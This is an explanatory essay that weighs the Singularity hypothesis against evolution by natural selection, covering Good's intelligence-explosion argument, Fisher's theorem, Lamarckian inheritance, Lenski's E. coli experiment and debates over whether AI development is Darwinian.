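# The Singularity hypothesis and whether machine intelligence grows as life evolves

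## What are the Singularity hypothesis and evolution by natural selection?

The Singularity hypothesis is the claim that AI able to improve AI will bring a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in intelligence far beyond the human level. The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic version of the argument in 1965, and the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge later named the hypothesis. Natural selection is the process that Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace proposed in 1858 to explain how living things change. Heritable variants differ in how many descendants they leave, so the make-up of the population shifts.

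Natural selection produced the only general intelligence that existed before computers, so it is the obvious comparison for machine intelligence. Proponents of the Singularity hypothesis often say that machines will improve through design and learning, as life never did, and some expect explosive growth because of this difference. Whether the difference supports that expectation depends on the details of both the hypothesis and natural selection.

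### Good's argument

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" and concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make.

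The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, supplied the missing step between "better than people can design" and an explosion. Suppose that people designed the first ultraintelligent machine. It can design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design, and people designed it, so it can design a machine more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each successor. If every machine does what it is capable of, a sequence of ever more intelligent machines follows.

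Good had sketched the idea three years earlier in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), which already drew on evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, only about a million of them in human form. Good inferred that the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Going from there to a baby, and then to a baby Newton, would mostly be a matter of expense. People could then teach the machine how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good's guess for the date was 1978. In the 1965 paper, Good considered it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but this does little to weaken the argument, which contains no dates.

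Chalmers restated the argument so that a critic can see which part to deny. Call a system AI if it is at least as intelligent as an average human, AI+ if it is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and AI++ if it is as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. There are three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

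Each premise holds only "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest. Chalmers defines "before long" as within centuries and "soon after" as within decades, so someone could accept every premise and still expect the move from human-level AI to superintelligence to take several decades.

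The argument depends most on the last premise, because an endless sequence of better machines could still produce only a small total improvement. If the first successor were 10% better than its designer, the next 5% better, the next 2.5%, and so on, the machines would keep improving forever without becoming more than about 21% better than the original designer. Good's reasoning shows that each machine can improve on the last, but not by how much or how quickly.

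### From the explosion to the Singularity

According to Chalmers, Vinge introduced the word "singularity" in an opinion article in 1983. It spread through *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a symposium sponsored by NASA. Vinge adopted Good's idea of a runaway growth in intelligence and concluded that existing models of the future stop working once greater-than-human intelligence drives progress. He compared the change to the advantage that human thought has over natural selection. Besides AI proper, he thought the superhuman intelligence might come from large computer networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He expected to be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

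Later writers used the term in different senses. Chalmers cites the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who sorts them into three schools. One, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, is about accelerating technological change in general. Vinge's is about the horizon beyond which nobody can predict. Good's is about the intelligence explosion, which is the sense that matters for the comparison with evolution.

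The idea of an intelligence explosion is often accompanied by that of a "speed explosion". Suppose that computer designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, the third takes six months, and so on, so the total never exceeds four years. Chalmers points out that a speed explosion is logically independent of an intelligence explosion, since machines could get faster without getting more intelligent, or the reverse. Physical limits would also stop the doubling well before speeds became infinite.

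The philosopher David Thorstad gives the most exact modern statement of the singularity hypothesis in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which argues against it. A singularity hypothesis is a claim that some quantity, here the general intelligence of artificial systems, will grow at an accelerating rate and that this growth will bring a break in human history. "Accelerating" can describe either exponential or hyperbolic growth. A quantity that doubles every two years grows exponentially. The absolute increase gets bigger each time, but every doubling takes two years, so a thousandfold rise takes twenty years. In hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the quantity approaches infinity at a definite date. Thorstad describes a model from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) in which intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has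 grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, however long it lasts. Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasts months or years, and slow if it lasts decades or longer.

In recursive self-improvement, the proposed mechanism behind the Singularity, AI systems improve themselves or design successors, which then do the same. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) applies the term both to a system that rewrites its own files and to one that builds an entirely new system. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Yudkowsky uses the term more narrowly, for improvements that increase a system's capacity to improve and not just its performance on some task. The same paper describes the singularity as the end state,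 the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism that drives the process.

### Natural selection

Darwin gave the example of a population of wolves. Some have longer legs, which let them run faster and catch more prey. They are less likely to starve, so they have more young, and the young tend to have long legs too. After many generations most of the wolves are long-legged. This happens without any wolf intending it or any breeder choosing which animals mate.

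The biologist Richard Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced the process to three conditions:

- Variation: individuals in a population differ in their bodies, physiology or behaviour.
- Differences in fitness: the different types survive and reproduce at different rates.
- Heredity: parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations.

As long as these conditions hold, the population will change. Fitness here means the expected number of descendants or copies that a variant leaves. Strength, health and intelligence matter to fitness only where they affect that number.

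People can consider applying this list of conditions to software because it is short. Lewontin stressed that it specifies no mechanism of inheritance, so traits could be passed on through culture instead of genes. It also doesn't require a struggle over scarce resources. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Nor does the list specify where new variants come from, though in biology the source happens to be random mutation.

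Selection can act on things that are not alive. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and colleagues on RNA, a molecule related to DNA, in a test tube with raw materials and a copying enzyme. Copying errors produced mutants, and some mutants copied faster. When a chemical that interferes with copying was present, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. If both started in equal numbers and kept doubling at those rates, the mutant would outnumber the original by about forty thousand to one after an hour.

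Philosophers have found exceptions to Lewontin's conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* describes a population that evolves even though its variants leave the same average number of offspring, because one variant breeds twice as fast. It also describes populations that meet every condition but don't evolve, because selection holds them at an equilibrium. The conditions are a good first test of whether a process is selection, but they are less reliable for predicting what the process will do next.

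### How fast selection works

The geneticist Ronald Fisher put a number on the process in 1930, in what he called the fundamental theorem of natural selection. In its simple form, for a population counted one generation at a time and without mutation, it is:

gain in mean fitness per generation = variance in fitness ÷ mean fitness

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, a measure of how much individuals differ. If half of a population of 1,000 has fitness 1.0 and half has fitness 1.1, the mean is 1.05. Each individual is 0.05 from the mean, so the variance is 0.05 squared, or 0.0025, and the predicted gain in mean fitness is 0.0025 ÷ 1.05, about 0.0024. Counting offspring gives the same answer. The first half leaves 500 offspring and the second half leaves 550, so the fitter type now makes up 550 of 1,050, or 52.4%, and the new mean is 1.0524.

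In general, selection multiplies each type's share of the population by its fitness divided by the mean fitness. The new mean is therefore the average of the squared fitnesses divided by the old mean. The average of the squares equals the square of the old mean plus the variance, so the new mean equals the old mean plus the variance divided by the old mean.

The formula implies that selection can only work with differences that already exist, and that it uses them up. After fifty generations in the example, 99% of the population has fitness 1.1, and the gain per generation is about a thirtieth of what it was at the start. Without new variants, average fitness can't rise above 1.1.

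Fisher worked with continuous growth rates, for which the gain is just the variance. The division by the mean appears when one counts whole generations, as Ahmed, Goodgold and Kothari (2025) show in *Cumulants, Moments and Selection*. Fisher did not think that fitness in nature always rises. Ten pages after the theorem, he subtracted further terms for a worsening environment and for crowding, as the biologist Alan Grafen (2020) recalls in *A simple completion of Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection*. The theorem isolates only the part of the change that is due to selection.

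Mutation adds a second term. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, the neuroscientist Kenneth Harris (2026) writes the total change as Fisher's quantity plus the average change in fitness from parents to their offspring. In biology this second term is usually negative, because most mutations that affect fitness reduce it. In a population whose members design their offspring, it could be large and positive. Suppose identical systems, all at fitness 1.0, each design successors at 1.1. Selection contributes nothing because there is no variance, but mean fitness rises by 0.1 in one generation, about forty times the gain in the worked example. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a difference between AI and life would appear in the second term.

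The mathematics leaves out ability, which is the subject of the Singularity hypothesis. The theorem is about copies, so it applies to ability only if more capable systems get copied more.

### How developers make an AI model

A developer begins with a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. In the first and longest stage of training, the network predicts the next fragment of text across an enormous collection of documents. Software repeatedly measures the error and adjusts every parameter in the direction that most reduces it, a method called gradient descent. The developer then turns the network into a useful assistant or agent by training it on examples of good answers and rewarding outputs that human raters prefer or that pass an automatic check, such as correct proofs or working code. Staff and outside evaluators test the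 model for ability and dangerous behaviour, and the developer decides whether to release it, either by running many identical copies for customers or by publishing the parameters for anyone to download. Other people retrain published models for their own purposes or train smaller models on a larger one's outputs, and the developer uses code, data and lessons from each model in the next. AI systems now help develop their successors by writing code and running experiments.

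### Three separate claims

People who contrast AI with evolution usually make three claims at once. The first is that AI improves through something other than selection among random variants. The second is that AI improves faster than living things do. The third, and boldest, is that the improvement accelerates itself, so that each gain makes the next come sooner. Someone who argues that "AI will explode" because "engineers and algorithms design AI" has gone from the first claim to the third without defending the third or explaining why it follows from the first.

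Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Spiegelman's RNA evolved by ordinary selection on a timescale of minutes, which is faster than most engineering projects, so selection can be fast and design can be slow. A fast process also need not accelerate. If an AI industry doubled the ability of its systems every two years forever, it would far outpace biology, but every doubling would still take two years.

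Recent AI research on recursive self-improvement makes the same distinction. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a research roadmap, accepts that AI systems may get better at improving AI over a few generations, but argues that sustained acceleration also depends on how long each generation takes and what resources it needs. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats the change from ordinary acceleration to self-amplifying growth as a threshold, defined by a "recursive reproduction number" for the whole research system. On this account, the threshold doesn't correspond to any particular level of intelligence, so a laboratory could have very capable AI doing much of its research, and be progressing faster than ever, without having crossed it.

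Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check the claim about mechanism by asking whether Lewontin's conditions describe how training works. Testing the claim about speed requires a common unit, since bacterial generations, gradient descent steps and product releases are very different units. The claim about self-acceleration is the hardest to test, because it concerns how the rate of progress changes over several rounds of AI-assisted research, and there have been few such rounds to observe. Researchers also disagree about this claim, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) finds them divided over whether an intelligence explosion is possible at all.

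## Why is machine intelligence said to grow in a different way from life?

The argument that machines will evolve differently from living things predates any AI able to help build its successor. In *Artificial Life*, the physicist J. Doyne Farmer and the lawyer Alletta Belin (1990) predicted that within fifty to a hundred years people would use either DNA or software to create new organisms that reproduce and evolve. They expected these organisms to change extremely fast, for two reasons. Animals can't hand down the skills they learn or the muscles they build, but artificial organisms could pass such improvements straight to their offspring. The improvements would also come from "conscious design rather than random guessing".

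Lamarckian inheritance, named after the French naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, is the passing on of improvements acquired during a lifetime. In Lamarck's theory, a giraffe that stretches its neck has longer-necked young. Farmer and Belin imagine a giraffe that thinks its young would do better with longer necks and edits their genes accordingly. They note that cars already evolve in roughly this way, because engineers change the blueprint between one model and the next. The new step would be for products to change their own blueprints.

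Vinge attributed the difference mainly to imagination. Animals can solve problems and invent things, but often no faster than natural selection, because real animals have to try something to find out whether it works. People can test possibilities in their heads, which Vinge thought lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection, though that figure was an impression, not a measurement. Machines would run the same kind of mental simulation much faster than people can.

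In a series of blog posts in 2008, many of them from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that machine intelligence could differ from life in the process that improves it. In *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*, now on the website Read the Sequences, he treats natural selection and human intelligence as two examples of an "optimization process", meaning anything that reliably finds rare good designs among a vast number of bad ones. Car parts put together at random would almost never make a vehicle, so whatever produces cars must be doing a lot of optimization. He distinguishes this process from its products. A cat is far more complicated than the cycle of mutation and selection that produced it, but cats don't change that cycle. People have invented writing and science, but with the same kind of brain as the first farmers. An AI that could redesign itself would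 be both the process and the product, which Yudkowsky considers a break with everything since the first living thing.

In *Intelligence Explosion* (2012), Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon listed practical advantages that software has over brains. The two that matter most here are that anyone with the hardware can duplicate a program, and that programmers can edit it and test the result in ways that nobody can with a brain.

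Taken together, these writers rely on four premises:

- Foresight directs variation, so new versions are better than random changes would be.
- New versions inherit acquired improvements, and copying can give an improvement to every instance at once.
- The cycle of making and testing a new version is short.
- The improver itself improves.

### Foresight

Mutations are random in the sense that needing one doesn't make an organism more likely to get it. Selection then keeps the ones that help, which makes it hard for evolution to reach a design when the steps towards it are harmful. Suppose a useful trait needs two mutations, and either one alone reduces relative fitness by 10%. After fifty generations, an animal with only one of them will have about 0.5% as many descendants as it would have had without it (0.9⁵⁰). The second mutation has to appear before the line dies out, whereas an engineer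 could make both changes at once.

In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, the philosopher David Pearce (2012) describes such obstacles as gaps in the fitness landscape and expects intelligent agents to "leap across" them. He is thinking mainly of people who edit their own genes, so foresight would make a difference to the evolution of living things as well as machines.

*Surprised by Brains* (Yudkowsky, 2008) tries to explain how leaping is possible through a dialogue between two observers who have watched life evolve but have never seen an intelligent being. The Skeptic can't see how brains could beat natural selection, since testing a mutation takes millions of trials in the real world. The Believer answers that brains can use "abstraction", which lets them learn from one design's performance about designs that nobody has tried. For example, an engineer who sees a beam snap under a load doesn't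 need to test thinner ones.

Life has something similar in the Baldwin effect, in which learning during a lifetime changes the course of genetic evolution even though offspring don't inherit what their parents learned. The economists Andrew Lo and Chaoyi Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, distinguish it from Lamarckian inheritance and cite the classic demonstration, a computer simulation that Geoffrey Hinton and Steven Nowlan published in 1987. Each simulated organism had twenty switches, and only one of the roughly one million possible settings gave any advantage. An organism with nineteen switches right did no better than one with none, so selection alone had no partial progress to favor. Hinton and Nowlan then let the genes fix some of the switches and leave the rest for the organism to set by guessing, up to a thousand times in its life. Organisms that found the right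 setting early had more offspring.

An organism born with more switches correctly fixed had fewer left to guess, so it tended to succeed sooner and have more young. Selection could now favor organisms that were nearly right. Within a few dozen generations, genes that fixed a switch the wrong way had almost disappeared. Learning had allowed selection to cross the kind of gap that Pearce describes.

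So evolution by natural selection does get some help from trials that organisms survive, but the help is limited. The organisms in the simulation guessed blindly, and whatever they found died with them. Later generations were slightly better guessers but had to find it again, whereas a research team can build on its notes.

### Inheritance and copying

A blacksmith's children don't inherit strong arms, because exercise changes muscle but reproduction copies DNA. To pass the muscles on, the blacksmith's body would need to have a way to determine which DNA changes would produce them, and then make those changes in the sperm or eggs. Training an AI model changes its parameters, so copying the file that contains them is enough for Lamarckian inheritance, in which acquired traits are passed on.

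Bacteria come much closer to this than giraffes do. Through horizontal gene transfer, they can pick up genes from their neighbours, including members of other species, and pass them on when they divide. Much antibiotic resistance spreads this way. Many bacteria also have an immune system, CRISPR, that cuts a short piece of DNA from an attacking virus and stores it in the bacterium's genome, so its descendants inherit the immunity. Farmer and Belin wrote that Lamarck's idea is not true of biological organisms, but they were wrong about these bacteria, which acquire an improvement during their lifetime, in response to a need, and pass it on.

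Bacteria usually acquire only a few genes or a snippet of a virus in this way, and the genes must already exist somewhere. A developer can make an exact copy of everything that a model learned in months of training, including abilities that no earlier model had. This difference in scale is large enough that the premise holds despite the counterexample.

The claim that an improvement reaches every instance at once applies when a developer replaces one version of a model with another. But if one of a million running copies works out something useful in the middle of a task, the discovery disappears at the end of the session unless the system or its users save it. In this respect, an AI instance without a lasting memory is like a cat. Yudkowsky observes that a cat learns all its life but the learning is lost when it dies, which is why cats' brains never accumulated anything.

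There are also barriers between one developer's models and another's. Hanson raised this in the comments under *Surprised by Brains*. When the ancestors of humans evolved better brains, chimpanzees couldn't acquire the new genes, so the improvement could spread only as humans spread. Ideas, however, spread by imitation, which has limited how far any group of people could get ahead of the rest. Hanson asked what would stop improvements from spreading from one AI to others. Yudkowsky replied that the important improvements would be changes to the machinery of thought, and that a human can't install a better cortex. This is a good answer for humans but a weaker one for rival AI systems, because their developers can read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and train on each other's outputs.

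### Short cycles

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain, and the experiment has run for decades. Every day the researchers move 1% of each population into a fresh flask, where it grows a hundredfold before the food runs out. This takes about 6.6 doublings, so the bacteria go through 6.6 generations a day, or about 186 in four weeks.

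AI companies now release new models weeks apart. If each release counts as a generation and one comes out every four weeks, the bacteria go through generations nearly two hundred times as fast, so machines don't have short cycles by this measure.

AI models could still have a large advantage in how much they improve per generation, and because bacteria go through so many more generations, any advantage for AI has to lie there. After 50,000 generations, which took about 21 years, Lenski's bacteria grew roughly 70% faster than their ancestor. That is an average gain of about a thousandth of a percent per generation, though the early generations contributed the most. At the average rate, the 186 bacterial generations between two AI releases would bring an improvement of 0.2%, and a company would be unlikely to announce a new model that was only 0.2% better than its last. But growth in a flask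 of sugar and ability in an AI model are different quantities, so the ratio of their percentage gains wouldn't be a meaningful comparison of speed.

One episode from the experiment suggests that the gain per generation is so small because each population has to find improvements through its own mutations. The flasks contain citrate, a chemical that *E. coli* normally can't eat when oxygen is present. After about 31,500 generations, or thirteen years, one of the twelve populations evolved the ability to eat it, while the other eleven still could not. Some *E. coli* outside the laboratory can also eat citrate, because they acquired a gene from other bacteria that lets them take it in. Acquiring a working gene this way can replace thousands of generations of search, but Lenski's populations had no other bacteria to acquire one from.

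AI has a much shorter cycle than animals with large brains. A human generation lasts about 25 years, and an AI developer releasing a model every four weeks would make more than three hundred releases in that time. Pearce relies on this contrast. He expects parents to choose and then design the genes of their children, so variation would be directed and the children would inherit the result. Even with this foresight and inheritance, he expects the gains to build up over hundreds or perhaps thousands of years, because each round has to wait for children to grow up.

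The number of events per second means little without knowing how much improvement each one brings. A defender of the premise could choose a smaller unit, since a training run consists of many small adjustments that each take seconds or less, and Vinge's mental simulations could be quicker still. But life has small units too. When Yudkowsky's Believer boasts about how quickly a brain can spot a fly, the Skeptic objects that chemical interactions in a cell take nanoseconds.

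The same goes for raw speed of thought. John Storrs Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, assumed that computers would keep improving as they had, and calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run a thousand times as fast as a person on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes, and produce a lifetime's intellectual work in a couple of weeks. Hall treated this separately from the question of whether such an AI could learn without limit. Vinge similarly distinguished a faster mind from a better one, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight.

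### Does life improve the way it evolves?

Yudkowsky admits that natural selection has sometimes altered its own workings, and gives cells, DNA and sex as examples. Sexual reproduction shuffles genes, so two useful mutations that arose in different animals can end up in the same descendant. Without it, both mutations would have to arise in the same line of descent. A cell wall keeps the products of a set of genes together, so the genes that made them get the benefit. Yudkowsky thinks such changes are very few, but so powerful that biologists divide the history of life by them.

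*Life's Story Continues* (2008) explains why changes that make evolution itself work better should be rare. A mutation that would speed up evolution a thousand generations later will die out first unless it also helps its carriers within the next couple of generations. This is why biologists still argue over the origin of sex, whose long-term benefits are easier to see than its immediate ones. Many other such changes may never have happened because they offered nothing to the first animals to have them.

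Commenters on the post thought he was underestimating biology. One argued that long-term and short-term benefits often coincide. For example, parasites constantly adapt to their hosts, so an animal whose young differ from it benefits immediately. Another pointed out that the genes for cone snail venom mutate at a very high rate, presumably because of some genetic control. If so, that control would be another change to the process of evolution itself, and nobody knows how many more such changes there are.

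Biologists have since made a broader case. Lewontin's three conditions were variation, differences in fitness, and heredity. Richard Watson, Rob Mills and colleagues (2015), in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, point out that evolution alters all three:

- The way an embryo develops determines which variations are possible. A mutation may change several parts of a limb together, so that they still fit each other, where separate changes would have ruined it.
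- Species change their surroundings and each other, which changes which traits succeed.
- The units that reproduce have changed too. Molecules that once copied themselves independently became parts of chromosomes, single cells became parts of animals, and some animals became members of colonies in which most individuals don't breed.

Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful heritable variation. Watson and colleagues are certain that evolvability changes, and they say that evolution has "repeatedly reinvented itself". It is less clear whether evolvability tends to improve, because an arrangement that suited past conditions could just as easily hinder future adaptation. According to them, the conventional view is that it does not, because natural selection can't prepare a species for an environment it has never encountered.

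Their own answer is more hopeful and comes from the study of learning. A neural network learns through many small adjustments to the connections between its parts, all made without foresight. Yet it can often deal with new examples, because it has picked up the pattern behind the ones it was trained on. Watson and colleagues argue that selection can adjust the connections between genes in an equivalent way, an idea Watson also developed with the biologist Eörs Szathmáry. If future environments share the underlying structure of past ones, a lineage could get better at evolving without looking ahead.

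If they are right, the claim that life never improves the process that improves it is false. The weaker claim that life does so rarely, slowly and without aiming to would still hold. Yudkowsky's argument needs only this weaker claim, because he compares a handful of such changes over billions of years with an AI that makes them deliberately and often.

It is less clear that AI meets the description. Yudkowsky had in mind a program that understands its own source code and can rewrite any part of it. Nobody can read the parameters of today's models the way a programmer reads code. AI systems help develop their successors, but mostly the way human researchers do. Yudkowsky also saw that a weak AI would gain nothing from access to its own design. He compared such an AI to a chimpanzee told to rewrite its own brain.

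### Human culture as a case in between

Human culture already satisfies most of the premises. People plan their inventions, teach them to others, and can revise ideas quickly. For this reason, Farmer and Belin consider culture Lamarckian and treat its arrival as a turning point in evolution. They write that in perhaps fifty thousand years, culture has taken people to the moon and given them the power to destroy or create life. Yudkowsky similarly argues that natural selection needs millions of years to produce a complex new design, while a programmer can design a machine with a hundred interdependent parts in an afternoon.

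The brain hardly changed during this time. Culture is therefore the best available evidence of what foresight and the inheritance of acquired improvements can do when the brains using them barely improve. They can evidently do a great deal. Someone can therefore use culture to argue that AI will change faster than life does, without relying on the idea that AI will redesign itself.

Culture also has weaknesses that software lacks. A child needs years of schooling to learn what its parents know, and learns only part of it. Farmer and Belin thought that the brain's limited ability to absorb information was already holding culture back, and that people had turned to computers to get around this limit.

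Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about how far writing, science and computers count as improvements to the improver. Yudkowsky considers them shallow compared with the brain itself, and invites the reader to try teaching chimpanzees to test their ideas by experiment. Hanson thought tools had long been improving one another. In *Fund UberTool?* (2008), he imagines a venture capitalist considering a company that plans to develop a set of tools, use each to improve the others, and keep the results to itself. Hanson grants that such "storms" of mutual improvement happen, but says they usually run out quickly. By his count, no more than three in history have substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

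The two positions are partly compatible. Three storms show that one can happen, but they are too few for anyone to expect one from any particular set of tools. Human brains also did the designing in all of Hanson's examples, and Yudkowsky expects that to change.

### Those who see continuity

In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), Kurzweil argues that machine intelligence will grow explosively because it is like life, not because it differs from it. He presents technology as a continuation of evolution and divides history into epochs, from physics and chemistry through biology and brains to technology and beyond. In his account, each epoch uses the methods of the one before to create the next, and progress speeds up because each supplies better tools for the one that follows.

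Farmer and Belin's view is closer to Kurzweil's than their phrase "fundamentally different" evolution suggests. They follow the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who used "evolution" for any increase in organisation, including the formation of stars. Under that definition, reproduction, culture and artificial life are successive accelerations of a single process. Whether artificial life is a new process or a new phase of an old one depends partly on how broadly we define "evolution".

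If the process is continuous, it makes sense to forecast by extending the historical curve. Yudkowsky thinks this is the wrong curve to extend. He accepts that progress on Earth has accelerated because one invention opens the way to others, and he says in *Life's Story Continues* that this can produce exponential growth even if the underlying process never changes. But the historical curve comes from a period in which the optimizer stayed almost the same. Once the optimizer improves too, he argues, the old curve is a poor guide to what comes next, and forecasters should ask instead how much improvement a given amount of optimization produces.

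This objection to Kurzweil is weaker because Yudkowsky offers no alternative curve. He says his case is still reasoning by analogy, which can support qualitative predictions at best. When a reader of *Surprised by Brains* asked how it was more than a surface analogy, he agreed that it wasn't and said he meant it to make a surprising outcome seem less absurd.

In the Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 5*, Hall discusses the "bootstrap fallacy", which was AI researchers' name at the time for the belief that a machine could go on improving itself indefinitely. They called it a fallacy because every program built to do so had stalled at a low level. Hall points out that by the same logic evolution should have stalled at single-celled life. Evolution has to search through more possible designs as organisms get more complicated, yet it kept going, so some technique must keep the search manageable.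 Science has kept going as well. Hall says the gene pool and the stock of scientific knowledge improve as useful mutations and discoveries spread, even though an animal can't improve its genes and a scientist's IQ is stable for life.

Hall concludes from this that a self-improving AI will look like the scientific community, only faster. He imagines a machine containing the equivalent of 100,000 very able people, each running at a hundred times human speed. He would call it superhuman, but he doesn't think it would understand anything those people couldn't, given enough centuries. In his view, one could forecast a future with AI by taking the graph of a purely human future and moving the dates earlier.

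Recent events partly support Hall's view. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's announcement in September 2026 that its AI agents had produced a proposed resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, about 10,000 agents tried different approaches at once, shared their findings and built on the promising ones. They reached the proposed solution in about 88 hours and spent another 17 formalizing it and checking it by computer. The agents seem to have worked more like a very fast research community than like a single mind rewriting itself.

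The four premises are compatible with this, because they concern how improvements arise and spread, which could happen in a community of agents as well as in a single one. The reply to Hall is that software blurs his distinction between individual and population. A discovery about how to train AI can change the ability of every member of the next population. No human community has been able to do that to itself; a scientific discovery changes what scientists know but not their brains. If AI populations can change in this way, the graph would need more than new dates.

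The last group of dissenters argues that the most important discoveries depend on luck. They accept that researchers plan and can work systematically within known ideas, but say that truly new ideas are by definition ones nobody knew to look for, so people stumble on them much as useful mutations arise by chance in evolution. If making AI much more intelligent depends on such discoveries, foresight will help less than its proponents expect. These sceptics often point out that engineers had birds and insects to study, and knew a great deal of physics, but still can't build anything that flies like a dragonfly.

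Others reply that the comparison with flight is selective, since no insect can carry three hundred people across an ocean. A search that relies on luck can also have a large advantage over another. Suppose that one random change in a million is useful, while one informed guess in a hundred is. The informed searcher still needs luck, but ten thousand times fewer attempts. The sceptics' best response is that nobody knows these odds for the discoveries in question. Abstraction applies lessons from some designs to similar ones, so it helps least with a design unlike any tried before.

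## Does AI development count as natural selection?

AI development can count as natural selection even if engineers plan every change. Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection (variation, differences in fitness, and heredity) do not specify where new variants come from. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks examined each condition and argued that AI development will meet all three.

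### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks expects variation because he expects many AI systems instead of one. Armies, companies and private users want different things from AI, so developers will make different versions. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of his textbook The AI Safety Book, adds that a group of different AI systems tends to be more accurate than a single one, which gives developers a reason to keep several kinds.

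Heredity, which Hendrycks calls retention, only requires that later systems resemble earlier ones. Developers can copy a model's parameters and adjust them, or train a new model on an old one's outputs. Even when they start from scratch, they reuse datasets, training methods and architectures (the plans for how a network's parts connect).

Fitness differs because people copy some systems more than others. Hendrycks gives the example of web browsers. Users left Internet Explorer for browsers such as Google Chrome, and Microsoft eventually replaced it with a browser built on the same underlying technology as Chrome, so Chrome's design spread even to a rival's product. The textbook predicts that people will copy "more useful-seeming" models more. "Seeming" matters because people can only choose by what they notice.

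These are examples and expectations rather than measurements, but the conditions are so easy to meet that examples are almost enough. Variation is the condition most open to dispute. Kruijssen (2026), in *Flawed in Nature, Perfect through Evolution*, argues that heritable variation doesn't arise naturally in modern AI, because models trained towards the same goal on the same data become more alike. He proves that if the task never changes, random changes to a fully trained model can't improve it on average. He therefore proposes mutating models deliberately in case the task does change. In simulations where the task shifted unpredictably, the mutated group contained the best model after about 80% of the shifts.

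Kruijssen's argument applies to models that share a goal. The variation Hendrycks has in mind comes from customers with different goals, and nothing makes a model that translates contracts converge with one that steers drones.

Hendrycks concludes that natural selection will certainly act on AI and that only its strength is uncertain. He thinks the strength depends on how fast AI systems adapt, how many different systems there are, and how hard their makers compete.

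### More and less Darwinian populations

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that this implies much. The conditions are minimal, and many things meet them. Hendrycks's own examples include car designs, languages, political parties and musical genres, yet Lewontin's conditions would be little help in forecasting next year's cars.

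The cells of a human body also meet the conditions. They differ from one another, pass their differences on when they divide, and may divide faster or slower as a result. But *Cancer and intercellular cooperation* reports the view that they are not a typical Darwinian population. Most of the time they cooperate to keep the body running rather than compete like rival bacteria.

Boudry and Friederich borrow their alternative from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith (2007) collected problem cases for three-condition summaries like Lewontin's. *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009) replaced the yes-or-no test with a "Darwinian space", which places each population along several axes, each measuring one property that affects how selection works. Wild animals and plants are close to the "paradigm" corner, where selection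 can build complex new adaptations. Slime moulds, empires and most computer viruses are further away.

Evolution needs copies that are accurate but not perfect. Boudry and Friederich cite a figure that complex cells miscopy at most one in ten billion letters of DNA. For a genome of three billion letters, about the length of the human one, that is at most 0.3 errors per copy on average. A computer can check a copied model file and repeat the copy if a single bit is wrong. Perfect copying preserves every improvement but supplies no new variants. Some computer viruses spread more than others, but most don't mutate, so Boudry and Friederich consider most of them a marginal case.

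**Source and size of variation.** If the variants in AI don't come from copying errors, they must come from designers. Designers can also replace a whole system at once, whereas evolution in the wild mostly works through small changes. Selection explains most of an eye's design because it preserved thousands of slight improvements. But when an engineer invents a new architecture and the market adopts it, selection explains why the architecture is common, not why it works.

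**Smoothness of the fitness landscape.** Biologists picture fitness as height on a landscape, with similar designs close together. *The evolutionary accessibility of cultural fitness landscapes* describes a population moving across it one mutation at a time, and only to a neighbour with higher fitness. These steps lead a long way up a smooth landscape, but on a rugged one the population gets stuck on the nearest small peak. A little extra training usually changes a model's behaviour only a little, which suggests a fairly smooth landscape. By contrast, one wrong character can stop an ordinary program from running. But ruggedness hinders people less than it hinders genes. The same paper lists modular design, communication and collaboration as processes that human culture has and genetic systems lack. For example, an engineer can perfect one module separately and then add it to a system that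 already works.

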